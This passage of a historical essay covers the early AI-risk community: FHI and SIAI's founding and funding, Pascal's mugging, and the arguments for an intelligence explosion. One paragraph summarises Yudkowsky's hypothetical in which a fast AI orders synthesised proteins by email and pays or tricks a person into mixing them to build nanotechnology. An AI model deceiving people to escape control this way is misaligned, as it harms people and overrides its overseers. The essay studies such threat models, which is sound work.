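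The argument that safety matters more than speed also does not settle how fast anyone should build AI. A year earlier, Bostrom had recommended developing superintelligence early for the sake of safety.

### Pascal's mugging

If a one-in-a-hundred-million change in probability can outweigh ten years of progress, a critic may suspect that the method would also justify absurd conclusions. Yudkowsky and Bostrom themselves wrote some of the best-known statements of this worry.

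*Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, October 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3↑↑3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is incomparably larger. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if one multiplies the number of victims by any probability that a sane person would write down, the product is still so large that one should pay. The name refers to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven justifies believing in God, though Yudkowsky's version doesn't need an infinite payoff.

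Yudkowsky was more worried about machines than about charities. In one formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. But a few symbols can describe a gigantic number, so the stakes of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. A human would dismiss such a threat, but an AI that followed the formula strictly would let the faintest chance of it override everything else, including the survival of the Earth. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

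Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, for the philosophy journal *Analysis*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds ten livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, he promises to come back the next day and use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. His expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, against the one he would give up, so he hands over the wallet. Bostrom did not offer a solution. His Pascal does not discount the future, is not averse to risk, and thinks that twice as many happy days are always twice as good, so he reasons much like the utilitarian of *Astronomical Waste*.

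People have proposed several solutions. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued that refusing to pay is as likely to save the victims as to kill them, so the two possibilities cancel. Another answered that people keep their word a little more often than chance, which is enough to matter with numbers this large. Hanson argued that the probability should fall as the number of victims rises, because hardly anyone can be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. This became known as a "leverage penalty". According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that it might make people dismiss such a situation even when it was probable enough to take seriously. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a 2015 post, makes the simpler proposal that some probabilities are too small to care about, but admits that the cut-off is a little arbitrary. It also complains that people had begun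 to call any argument that combines a low probability with high stakes "Pascal's mugging".

That complaint is fair in Bostrom's case. He put the risk at 25 per cent or more, and large stakes are no reason to ignore a danger that likely. But one person or one small institute may make only a tiny difference to the danger, and here the objection has more force. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger in a pub asks only for a pint. He needs no magic, because he can point to plausible facts about the long-term future and to the minute chance that any everyday act will affect it. Answering him means showing that some projects change the odds by more than a vanishing amount, and in a known direction. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives examples that plausibly do, such as surveys of nearby asteroids, but it was much harder to tell what research on superintelligence would achieve.

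### People who may never exist

Another objection is that the trillions of lives lost each second belong to people who do not exist, and never will if humanity dies out, so it is not obvious that anybody has been wronged.

Bostrom replied to this in the same paper by considering a utilitarian whose duties are only to people who exist now or who will in fact come to exist. For this person, human extinction is bad because it cuts short the lives of the living. Bostrom assumed that about six billion people would lose an average of forty years each. He conceded that this loss is roughly on the scale of other continuing tragedies, such as poverty, hunger and disease, and that preventing extinction would therefore be very important but would not automatically come first.

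He then argued that some people already alive might live to enjoy the resources of the galaxies, because superhuman intelligence might arrive within their lifetimes or medicine might stop ageing. Given how often technological forecasts fail, he thought nobody could confidently put the chance below about one per cent, and one per cent of an astronomically large benefit may still be astronomical. He admitted that the benefit might be smaller, since Bill Gates did not seem dramatically happier than many people of modest means. But future technology might turn resources into longer lives and greater mental capacity, and he saw no clear reason why those should become less valuable as they increased.

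This reply is weaker than the main argument. It depends on the transhumanist hope of living for perhaps billions of years, and it multiplies a small probability by a vast benefit, the step that Pascal's mugger exploits. It also leads to a different policy. Somebody who cares only about people already alive has a reason to hurry that the total utilitarian lacks, because those people may die of old age before the technology arrives. Bostrom accepted this and wrote that such a person would have to balance the risk of ageing against the risk of catastrophe.

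### James Martin's gift

This was an unconventional research proposal. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscientist and one of the first people Bostrom hired, wrote the final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, when the institute closed. "The most surprising thing is that the institute ever started," he wrote (Sandberg, 2024). He explained that academic funders like research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and an obvious department, and that FHI began with none of these. He warned that his report was a kind of oral history and not unbiased.

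The money came from James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur who had become a futurist and written more than a hundred books. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard from Julian Savulescu, another Oxford philosopher interested in human enhancement, that Martin was planning to pay for research on the future at the university. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office and, according to institute legend, also charmed Martin at a dinner for donors. Ough calls the details hazy. Martin died in 2013, and Bostrom can no longer say which dinner happened when.

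In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. Most of it went to other parts of what became the James Martin 21st Century School, a group of institutes working on the century's problems. Bostrom's share was enough to pay a few people for three years. Martin believed that humanity faced a "make or break century" of interlocking crises. Within the School, FHI was to study the long-term, overarching questions while the other institutes took more specific topics. Sandberg recalled that Martin also argued for FHI when he visited Oxford. FHI shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, an Oxford group founded in 2003.

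The first web page of the Future of Humanity Institute, still marked as under construction, announced that it wanted to become "humanity's best effort at understanding its own long-term prospects". It listed four research programmes:

- global catastrophic risks, including the biggest threats to human survival and cost-effective ways to reduce them
- maximising human potential, through technologies that might improve thinking, mood, lifespan and reproductive choices
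- the ethics and public perception of human enhancement
- the impacts of future technologies and human transformation

None of the four programmes on the page was specifically about AI, and the page does not mention superintelligence. AI appears only in the last programme, on how "radical technologies such as molecular manufacturing or artificial intelligence" would influence the future. Two of the programmes were about enhancing humans, the subject Bostrom shared with Savulescu, which was much closer than AI to what medical ethicists already studied. Oxford's decision to take on FHI is therefore not evidence that the university had accepted the case for worrying about AI.

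### Enhancement pays the bills

FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, an EU-funded study of the ethics and social effects of human enhancement that ran from 2006 to 2008. Researchers from FHI and Oxford's Uehiro Centre were responsible for the work on cognitive enhancement, meaning drugs and other methods for improving memory or thinking. According to Sandberg, they wanted to deliver what the grant required while keeping some time for the questions that interested them more.

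Besides its director, FHI had only three salaried researchers in these years, but it reported 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg admits that the researchers wrote a fair amount of this to satisfy grants. The institute also had to appoint people whose work made sense to the academics from other departments on its hiring panels. Somebody at the institute later complained in an online discussion that it had to chase academic grants because it had too little private money, and that private donors might then see the less relevant work done for those grants as a reason not to give.

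Some of the work was closer to Bostrom's original concerns. A workshop in 2007 led to a technical plan for copying a human brain into a computer. *Global Catastrophic Risks* came out the following year, and FHI held a conference on the same subject from 17 to 20 July 2008. Future of Humanity Institute (2008) advertised the conference as a way to increase academic interest in a neglected area. Yudkowsky spoke there, but AI was only one of several topics. EarthSky's *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* reports that when Bostrom discussed the conference with the science broadcaster, the catastrophes he ranked high for the near to middle term were nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social or economic collapse.

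### The participants' guesses

During the conference, the organisers asked participants in an informal survey to guess the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom published the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (2008).

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
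| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction. For every other cause, the median estimate falls steeply between a billion deaths and extinction, but for AI both figures are 5 per cent. The participants apparently thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would probably kill everyone. The medians come from separate questions, though, so they don't show how any single participant reasoned.

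The numbers themselves deserve little weight. The respondents had chosen to attend a conference on global catastrophes, and the report does not give the number who answered. It leaves out blank answers, but Sandberg and Bostrom pointed out that some blanks may have meant zero, and that counting them as zeros would have lowered the medians. They also warned of familiar biases, such as judging a danger more probable when it comes easily to mind. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom cautioned that the respondents might not represent wider expert opinion.

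The participants also disagreed about whether governments should fund AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement. Some opposed funding, while others wanted crash programmes so that these technologies would end up in the right hands and could help against other risks.

### The chapter that got out of hand

AI became a core subject at FHI between 2009 and 2011. The institute's members had discussed the danger from AI for years, and Sandberg says it was among the risks that worried them most, but it had not been central to their academic research. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk in general. The chapter on AI kept growing because the problems of a machine that could improve itself were deeper and more numerous than he had expected. He eventually dropped the rest and turned that chapter into *Superintelligence*, published in 2014.

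Meanwhile, FHI's work on enhancement was ending. The ENHANCE project had finished in 2008, and by about 2010 the researchers had decided that cognitive enhancement would probably matter little in the coming years compared with AI and global catastrophes. FHI could have continued the work, since academics and the public were still interested in it.

In January 2011 FHI held its first conference devoted to AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, where participants read an early manuscript of Bostrom's book. Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind, spoke there. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong that year and Daniel Dewey in 2012 to do technical research on AI safety.

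Ough connects the change with events outside Oxford, where the long slump in AI research was ending and machine learning had begun to advance. This may explain why the subject kept growing at FHI, but it explains less convincingly how the change began. Bostrom had started writing in 2009, three years before the image-recognition results that persuaded many computer scientists to take neural networks seriously. Sandberg's account, in which Bostrom spent more and more time on the argument itself just as an old project ran out, fits the dates better, though it is also how an institute would like to describe itself.

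The change came as FHI's original funding was running out. The James Martin School supported the institute well beyond the first three years, but its direct funding ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*. The institute continued with money from new donors.

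## Who else belonged to the community, and who paid?

SIAI had no university backing and no benefactor on the scale of James Martin. A few rich people, several from the technology business, paid for much of its work. Some smaller organisations worried about the same dangers and shared advisers, conferences and readers with SIAI and FHI. Only one of these smaller groups focused mainly on AI, and it wanted to help people build AGI.

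### The smaller organisations

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to protect humanity from existential risks. According to the foundation's *Advisory Board*, he had been a cryonicist since 1989 (cryonicists hope that future medicine can revive people frozen after death) and had started a project to develop a floating city in the Caribbean. The foundation's mission statement, which LittleSis' *Lifeboat Foundation* reproduces, names genetic engineering, nanotechnology and "robotics/AI" as technologies that people might misuse, the same three that Joy had picked out in *Wired*. Lifeboat wanted to speed up defences, such as new ways to fight viruses, and to build self-sustaining space colonies in case the defences failed. It also thought Joy's remedy, relinquishment, might be feasible in some situations.

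According to a 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article on the Lifeboat Foundation, the group concentrated on dangers that could wipe out all life and was collecting money for countermeasures. Some of the article's evidence that important people shared this concern was weak. It counted the investor Warren Buffett among those worried about human extinction, but he had been talking about his company, which he said would be "vulnerable to extinction" if its policies covered nuclear, biological and chemical risks.

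Lifeboat relied on SIAI's ideas about AI. *AIShield*, by Bach, Berleant, Potapov and other advisers, argues that the best defence against unfriendly AI is Friendly AI, and supports MIRI's proposal for it. It says such machines should have enough empathy to "feel our pain and share our hopes". Because the text uses the name MIRI, its present wording dates from 2013 or later and is weak evidence of Lifeboat's views in the 2000s. The foundation mostly published programmes of this kind and recruited advisers. It now claims more than 3,000 board members, including five Nobel laureates, but boards of that size are closer to a list of sympathisers.

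Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN) in December 2002 and announced it the following month (Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, 2003). Treder came from business, and Phoenix was director of research. They wanted people to use Drexler's kind of nanotechnology widely and for good purposes, with "effective administration" to limit malicious uses. In April 2003 they published a list of eleven serious risks (*CRN publishes list of future nanotech dangers*, 2003), though Phoenix stressed that the findings were preliminary.

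CRN worried mostly about what people would do to one another. Treder explained that "responsible" in the centre's name meant, first, preventing an arms race and stopping any one country, bloc or company from monopolising the technology. He also wanted to share the benefits, regulate the effects on the environment and avoid severe economic disruption. AI was a side subject for CRN. In a column for Nanotechnology Now, Treder listed it with genetic engineering and nanotechnology as a possible source of a sudden break in history, after which society "and perhaps humans themselves" could not be the same.

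CRN later set up a task force of outside experts. Treder said in the announcement, which ScienceBlog carried, that the task force would establish the facts about advanced nanotechnology before recommending policies. According to *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006), its members published their first eleven essays that March in the journal *Nanotechnology Perceptions*, with AI among the subjects. Of the smaller groups, CRN probably has the best claim to have done its own research, but very little of it was about AI.

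In 2004, a year before FHI, Bostrom also founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) with the bioethicist James Hughes. It held the "technoprogressive" view that technology can make people freer and happier if it is safe and fairly shared. By its own description on Idealist's *Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, it worked by promoting and publicising other thinkers. IEET's *2024 Progress Report 2025 Plans* (2024) lists the questions it was formed to debate, including which technologies will affect people most in this century and how much accelerating change to expect, but none of them mentions AI.

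Goertzel's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute was the exception. Its main contribution was to bring together researchers who wanted to build AGI. In May 2006 it held a workshop for them near Washington, which led to a regular series of AGI conferences.

### Shared advisers and OpenCog

These groups shared many of the same people, so the number of organisations exaggerates how many people were working on these questions. Treder ran CRN, was a fellow of IEET, and is listed on the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board. Bostrom had co-founded both IEET and the World Transhumanist Association, and SIAI sponsored the association's annual conference in August 2004 and again in Caracas in July 2005. Kurzweil wrote an approving comment for CRN's essays and helped SIAI start its own conference two months later.

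As SIAI's director of research, Goertzel connected the institute to people who were trying to write an AGI. His OpenCog project was a framework in which several AI methods were meant to work together on one shared store of knowledge. Google paid OpenCog's interns through Summer of Code, a programme that gives students money to write free software, so OpenCog's first season cost SIAI little.

At SIAI's 2009 conference, Goertzel, its director of research, spoke on "Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists" as pathways to beneficial AGI, and Yudkowsky, its best-known research fellow, spoke on cognitive biases and giant risks. The talks give a fair idea of how differently the two men spent their time. Goertzel later became one of SIAI's critics.

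### The Singularity Summits

SIAI started the Singularity Summit in 2006 with Kurzweil and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal. The first summit was a day of talks and panels at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Drexler and Yudkowsky spoke, as did the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and the environmental writer Bill McKibben, neither of whom shared Kurzweil's enthusiasm.

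The dates below come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Most of the details up to 2010 come from *SIAI* (2011), in which an outsider who was deciding whether to donate examined the institute's tax returns.

| Date | Place | Money and attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford University | Free entry |
| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco Bay Area | Free entry; cost SIAI $101,577 |
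| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | First Summit with entry fees and sponsors |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | Larger than in 2008 |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Reportedly the largest so far; first to make a surplus |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | SIAI's programme income for the year: $282,134 |
| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | SIAI's programme income for the year: $295,086 |

The attendance comparisons are based on SIAI's own estimates. The programme income figures come from tax filings, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. Up to 2010 all programme income came from the Summit, but by 2011 SIAI also ran rationality training camps, so the last two figures may include income from those.

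SIAI was a small AI charity, but it spent time on the Summit, a conference about the future in general, partly to attract people to its cause. In February 2011 its staff listed "evangelism" among their activities, meaning getting more people interested and laying the groundwork for a team that would one day build a Friendly AI. The Summit also brought press coverage, including articles in *Time*, *The Guardian* and *Popular Science*, and gave speakers a chance to meet wealthy people. DeepMind's founders used the 2010 Summit to approach Thiel.

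Singularity University, a Silicon Valley teaching organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded, announced in December 2012 that it was acquiring the Summit. Some supporters were pleased that SIAI could now concentrate on research, while others feared that the new owner would weaken the Summit's focus on the long term. SIAI's accounts for 2012 and 2013 show almost $700,000 from asset sales, which probably includes the sale of the Summit.

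### Overcoming Bias and LessWrong

Hanson launched *Overcoming Bias*, a blog about systematic mistakes in reasoning, in November 2006 and opened it to guest contributors. Yudkowsky became the most prolific of them. His posts on Pascal's mugging and on his own early errors first appeared there, and in late 2008 he and Hanson argued there at length about how fast an intelligence explosion would go.

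In February 2009 Yudkowsky set up *LessWrong*, a community blog where readers could publish their own posts. By April he had finished the Sequences, a long series of essays that begins with the basics of evidence and belief and moves on to AI. Much of the series has no obvious connection with the danger from AI, but the blogs attracted talented people, as Yudkowsky had hoped a book on rationality would. Many of SIAI's visiting fellows had first heard of the institute on *LessWrong*.

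The blogs also brought in outsiders who were more interested in doing good than in technology. In June 2010 GiveWell, a charity evaluator, responded to several requests for its opinion of SIAI. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), the writer admitted that everything he knew about the subject came from the two blogs and a conversation with Michael Vassar, SIAI's president. He was interested in the community partly because so many of its members thought analytically about how to do as much good as possible.

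The outsider who examined the tax returns had also become curious about SIAI through *LessWrong*. After reading about the visiting fellows and a rationality camp, this reader pledged to pay for somebody to attend the camp, then downloaded eight years of returns to see if SIAI deserved more money. The reader decided that it did, but still had to find an amount that would not cause trouble at home.

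Yudkowsky's most unusual publicity was a novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he began to publish in February 2010. Its Harry thinks like a reader of *LessWrong*. Later surveys found that at least four of the institute's major donors in 2013 had first heard of the institute through the story. By 2010 the community was also visible enough to appear in other people's fiction. Greg Egan's *Zendegi*, published in June of that year, has characters and ideas inspired by *Overcoming Bias* and the Friendly AI project.

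### SIAI's donors

In its first years SIAI depended on gifts from individuals, above all its co-founders Brian and Sabine Atkins. From 2002 to 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. According to its tax returns, no public funds went into these grants because he was also an officer, so the money probably came from insiders, most likely the Atkinses. Their total giving was perhaps not very large by later standards, since MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists everybody who has given at least $500,000 since 2000, including several anonymous donors, and the Atkinses are not on it.

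SIAI's 2006 return gives an opening balance of $95,105, but based on the previous year's return it should have been $165,284. The reader who found the gap concluded that SIAI had left about $70,000 of programme costs out of its 2005 accounts, and that no money was missing.

Thiel's support substantially increased SIAI's funding. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he led a "Singularity Challenge", which matched other people's donations up to $100,000. Donors gave enough to claim the full amount, so the campaign raised at least $200,000, about twice what SIAI had in hand on 1 January 2006. Thiel joined SIAI's board of advisers on 13 February. In 2007 he gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000, a total of $323,000.

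A handful of people supplied most of SIAI's money. The reader had expected a broad base of small donors and admitted to having been "out to lunch" about that. Donations had risen steadily, with a marked jump in 2006. SIAI had taken in more than it spent every year except 2008, when it used some of the surplus from 2007. It still did not have enough in reserve to last a year, so losing a major donor would have forced it to cut its programmes.

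In 2009 SIAI received $432,139 in gifts and $194,686 from the Summit. A former contractor stole $118,803, equal to nearly a fifth of that year's income. SIAI went to court and eventually recovered part of the money.

Its finances improved quickly afterwards. In 2010 SIAI received $914,898, including $756,002 in donations, and spent $644,669. It ended the year with net assets of $439,831, enough for about eight months at that rate. On 21 December 2010 Jaan Tallinn, one of the developers of Skype, and Edwin Evans began to match donations up to $125,000 for a month. MIRI lists both men, along with Thiel's foundation, as donors of half a million dollars or more. In 2011 SIAI spent $955,744, slightly more than it received.

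SIAI's largest regular expense was its staff and visiting fellows. In the February 2011 conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, SIAI's staff said Yudkowsky earned around $80,000 a year and Vassar $60,000. Amy Willey Labenz, by then chief operating officer, earned about $50,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The visiting fellows received room and board in a house that SIAI paid for, and some received a further $1,500 a month. The fellows cost about $15,000 a month in total. Together, the salaries and the fellows' costs came to roughly $406,000 a year. Yudkowsky's pay looks higher in the 2009 return, at about $95,000, because the payroll company had entered a month of his 2010 salary a year early.

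CALO, a single mainstream project of the same decade, was far bigger. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded it from 2003 to 2008 to try to build a software office assistant that could learn from its user. Apple's Siri later grew out of it. Histories of the project usually put its cost at about $150 million, or $30 million a year, so CALO spent as much in eight days as SIAI did in all of 2010. Hundreds of researchers at some two dozen institutions worked on CALO. It was large even for its field, but DARPA was funding many other AI projects at the same time.

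## Why did they expect an intelligence explosion?

SIAI was tiny compared with a project like CALO, but some of its staff hoped that a small team would build the first superhuman mind. They thought the team would only have to write a seed AI, which would then improve itself, perhaps very fast. The founders' case depended mostly on this expectation of speed. If machine intelligence grew slowly, people would have years to notice and correct mistakes, and AI would be one dangerous technology among several.

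### Good's argument

I. J. Good had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. He gave talks on AI in October 1962 and January 1963 and turned them into a paper, which he finished in May 1964 according to his own note in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Later writers date its publication to 1965 or 1966. The famous passage in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) is only three sentences long. Set out as steps, it runs:

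1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, on one condition.

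People who quote the passage often leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The longer version, which includes the condition, appears in an extract from a later book on the e-book site Bookmate. Good's paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, which is close to what Yudkowsky believed in 2000. Docility, which Good mentioned in half a sentence, later became SIAI's main subject.

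The argument for a single step is better than it looks. Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is better than they are at designing machines. It can then design a machine better than any that people could, including itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on. But this shows only that each machine is better than the last. If the improvements shrink fast enough, the machines' ability levels off, just as the sum 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never passes 2.

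Good also compared his machine with any one person, but thousands of specialists work together to design a computer. A machine cleverer than each of them may still be worse at the job than all of them together. The physicist David Deutsch raised a related objection, writing that he saw no reason to single out AI, since the world already has billions of humans. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of such objections, gives the usual answer that digital minds could run faster than people, copy themselves and pursue the same goals. It treats these advantages as large enough to transform the world even before any self-improvement.

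SIAI adopted Good's reasoning as its official premise. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2010 statement of the institute's case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with Good and describes SIAI's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky set out his reasons most fully in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). In a draft dated August 2006, he wrote that, as far as he could tell, there were no major works on the subject to cite (Yudkowsky, 2006).

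His central idea was recursive self-improvement. An AI that became better at programming would become better at rewriting itself, and each rewrite would make it better at the next. Nothing before had done this to any great extent. Natural selection improves animals, but the process itself stays much the same, apart from rare changes such as the evolution of sex. People learn and pass on what they learn, but their brains are much like those of 10,000 years ago, whereas an AI could rewrite the part of itself that does the thinking.

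Sceptics often replied that progress in AI was notoriously slow. Yudkowsky answered with the story of the first nuclear reactor. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed power from the atom as "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team was building a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. The reaction in such a pile depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. It dies out if k is below one and grows by itself if k is above one. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between layers 56 and 57. His team finished layer 57 on 1 December 1942 and the next day drew out the last control rod a little at a time. The radiation repeatedly rose and levelled off until mid-afternoon, when it kept climbing. By then k was 1.0006, and the radiation was doubling every two minutes.

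Yudkowsky argued that the speed of research is a poor guide to the speed of what researchers are trying to build. The physicists needed years to build the nuclear pile, but the reaction ran at the speed of neutrons. The pile's behaviour also changed abruptly, though the team had added material slowly and steadily. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements. One improvement then sets off a chain of about 1,700 before the process stops. If the average is 1.0006, the chain can go on for ever, even though the two programs might be almost identical.

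Fermi could control his pile only because a few of the neutrons from fission arrive about ten seconds late. These late neutrons raise the average time between generations of neutrons to about a tenth of a second. If the pile had reached the same k without the late neutrons, its radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The story shows that slow research can end in a sudden explosion, but it is much weaker evidence that AI research will. Fermi could measure k and predict when it would pass one. Nobody had measured anything like it for a program that improves itself, and the known examples did not look promising. Yudkowsky himself later asked why Eurisko had stopped making progress, and why nobody gets ever faster programs by repeatedly running an optimising compiler, which makes other programs faster, on its own code. The compiler does speed itself up, but the faster version applies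 the same optimisations as before, so there is little to gain from another round. Uranium atoms are also equally easy to split, whereas a programmer, human or not, will probably find the easy improvements first.

Yudkowsky's other example of sudden change was human evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and the prefrontal cortex is about six times as large. Natural selection produced this difference gradually, and its pressure did not suddenly increase when humans appeared. Yet he argued that at some point in the last few tens of thousands of years, our ancestors crossed a threshold and went "from caves to skyscrapers". He took this as a sign that modest changes to a brain can make an enormous difference to its owner's abilities.

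He thought people underestimated such jumps because they usually compare humans with one another. His 2006 draft describes the entire range from village idiot to Einstein as a small dot on the range from amoeba to human. An AI could slowly pass the mouse and the chimpanzee while everyone still called it dumb, then cross the human range in a month. He did not find this exact story plausible, mainly because he did not expect the earlier progress to be so steady. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, still uses the comparison with early humans. It adds that the human threshold may have required several abilities to be good enough at once, so an AI could lag behind in one of them and then jump when that ability caught up.

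The human example is good evidence that intelligence can have huge effects, but less clearly evidence of a sudden rise in intelligence. By Yudkowsky's own account, brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years. The skyscrapers came from what people with those brains learned and taught one another over hundreds of generations. That fits at least as well with Hanson's view that progress comes from large communities sharing small discoveries.

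### A year of thought in 31 seconds

Yudkowsky made a separate argument from the physics of computers. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times a second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, half a millionth of the speed of light. Each operation at a synapse uses more than a million times the minimum energy that physics requires. Yudkowsky concluded that, without making a brain smaller or running it colder, it is physically possible to build one that computes a million times as fast as a human brain, which would let it do a year's thinking in 31 seconds.

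Yudkowsky expected the objection that an AI might think fast but still be unable to act fast. He answered that a fast mind in a slow world would first look for faster ways to act. In one route he imagined, the AI works out how to design proteins and emails DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order. It then pays somebody to mix the contents of the vials, or tricks them into it, and uses the resulting molecules to build better and better tools until it has Drexler's nanotechnology. He guessed that this would take about a week, which is 19,500 years to a mind running a million times as fast as ours. He stressed that he had made the route up and that a cleverer mind would probably find a better one.

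The case for an intelligence explosion relies heavily on what an AI could work out by thinking. But more thinking can't reveal how an untested molecule behaves unless the theory is already good enough to replace the experiment. Otherwise, the AI has to wait for the result, just as a human researcher would.

Yudkowsky did not think slow computers were the main thing holding AI back. He preferred to say that better hardware reduces how much understanding programmers need to build AI. Natural selection was the extreme case, since it produced intelligence with an enormous amount of computation and no understanding. But better hardware does nothing to make an AI friendly, so he expected faster chips to make it easier to build an AI that was not Friendly. More hardware might also be enough to cause a jump in an AI's intelligence, if a promising prototype attracted $100 million and its owners bought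 a thousand times as much computing power. He doubted that this would make the AI anything like a thousand times as intelligent, but admitted that he could not calculate the effect.

Yudkowsky gave three reasons for assuming that jumps in intelligence could be arbitrarily large: the assumption was conservative, it discouraged people from building AI they did not understand, and he thought it was probably true. The first two are reasons to plan for a large jump even if one is unlikely, and only the third is a reason to expect one. He was fairly open about this. He wanted plans that would still work if an AI stayed near the human level for years, but he worried more about plans that relied on it staying there.

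### What the argument needs

A toy model makes the missing premise easier to see. It is only an illustration, and none of the founders based their forecasts on it. Let *I* be the intelligence of a machine, with *I* = 1 at the start, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = c · I^p

The constant *c* sets the pace. The exponent *p* stands for the returns to added intelligence, meaning how much faster the machine improves as it becomes more intelligent. If *p* = 0, added intelligence does not speed up improvement, and *I* rises in a straight line. If *p* = 1, a machine that is twice as intelligent improves twice as fast. With *c* = 0.1 a year, every version of the machine begins by improving at 10 per cent a year.

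| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | diverges |

For *p* = 1 the solution is e^(ct), and for any other value it is (1 + (1 − p)ct)^(1/(1 − p)). When *p* = 1.5, the expression in the outer brackets falls to zero at year 20, so *I* goes to infinity. In reality, the supply of chips or some other limit that the model ignores would constrain growth long before then.

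All three machines satisfy Good's argument, because in every column intelligent machines produce still more intelligent ones. Yet one machine only quadruples in intelligence over 20 years, while another explodes. The disagreement about an intelligence explosion is therefore largely about *p*. Early progress is a poor guide to *p*, because the columns still look much alike after five years. An explosion can also be slow when *p* is above one. With *p* = 1.1, the model takes a century to diverge, and the machine reaches only 9.3 after 20 years.

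Yudkowsky's argument about neurons is mostly about *c*. If a mind ran a million times as fast and never had to wait for an experiment or a new chip, *c* might be 100,000 a year, and even with *p* = 0.5 its intelligence would grow more than a billionfold in a year. Someone who accepts his figures for speed can therefore expect dramatic growth without assuming high returns, as long as they also believe that thinking time is the main limit on progress.

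This mathematics is still under discussion, now that AI companies use AI in their own research. Toby Ord, a philosopher formerly at FHI, argued in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that growth towards a vertical asymptote, as in the last column, is harder to achieve than recent economic models had suggested. Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord also thought that people had neglected how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes, which affects the speed of growth. In Fermi's pile, the same k would have given a doubling time of two minutes or a tenth of a second, depending on when the neutrons arrived.

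### Hanson's record of growth

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about the intelligence explosion on *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. MIRI later published their posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI that suddenly improves itself far beyond everything around it.

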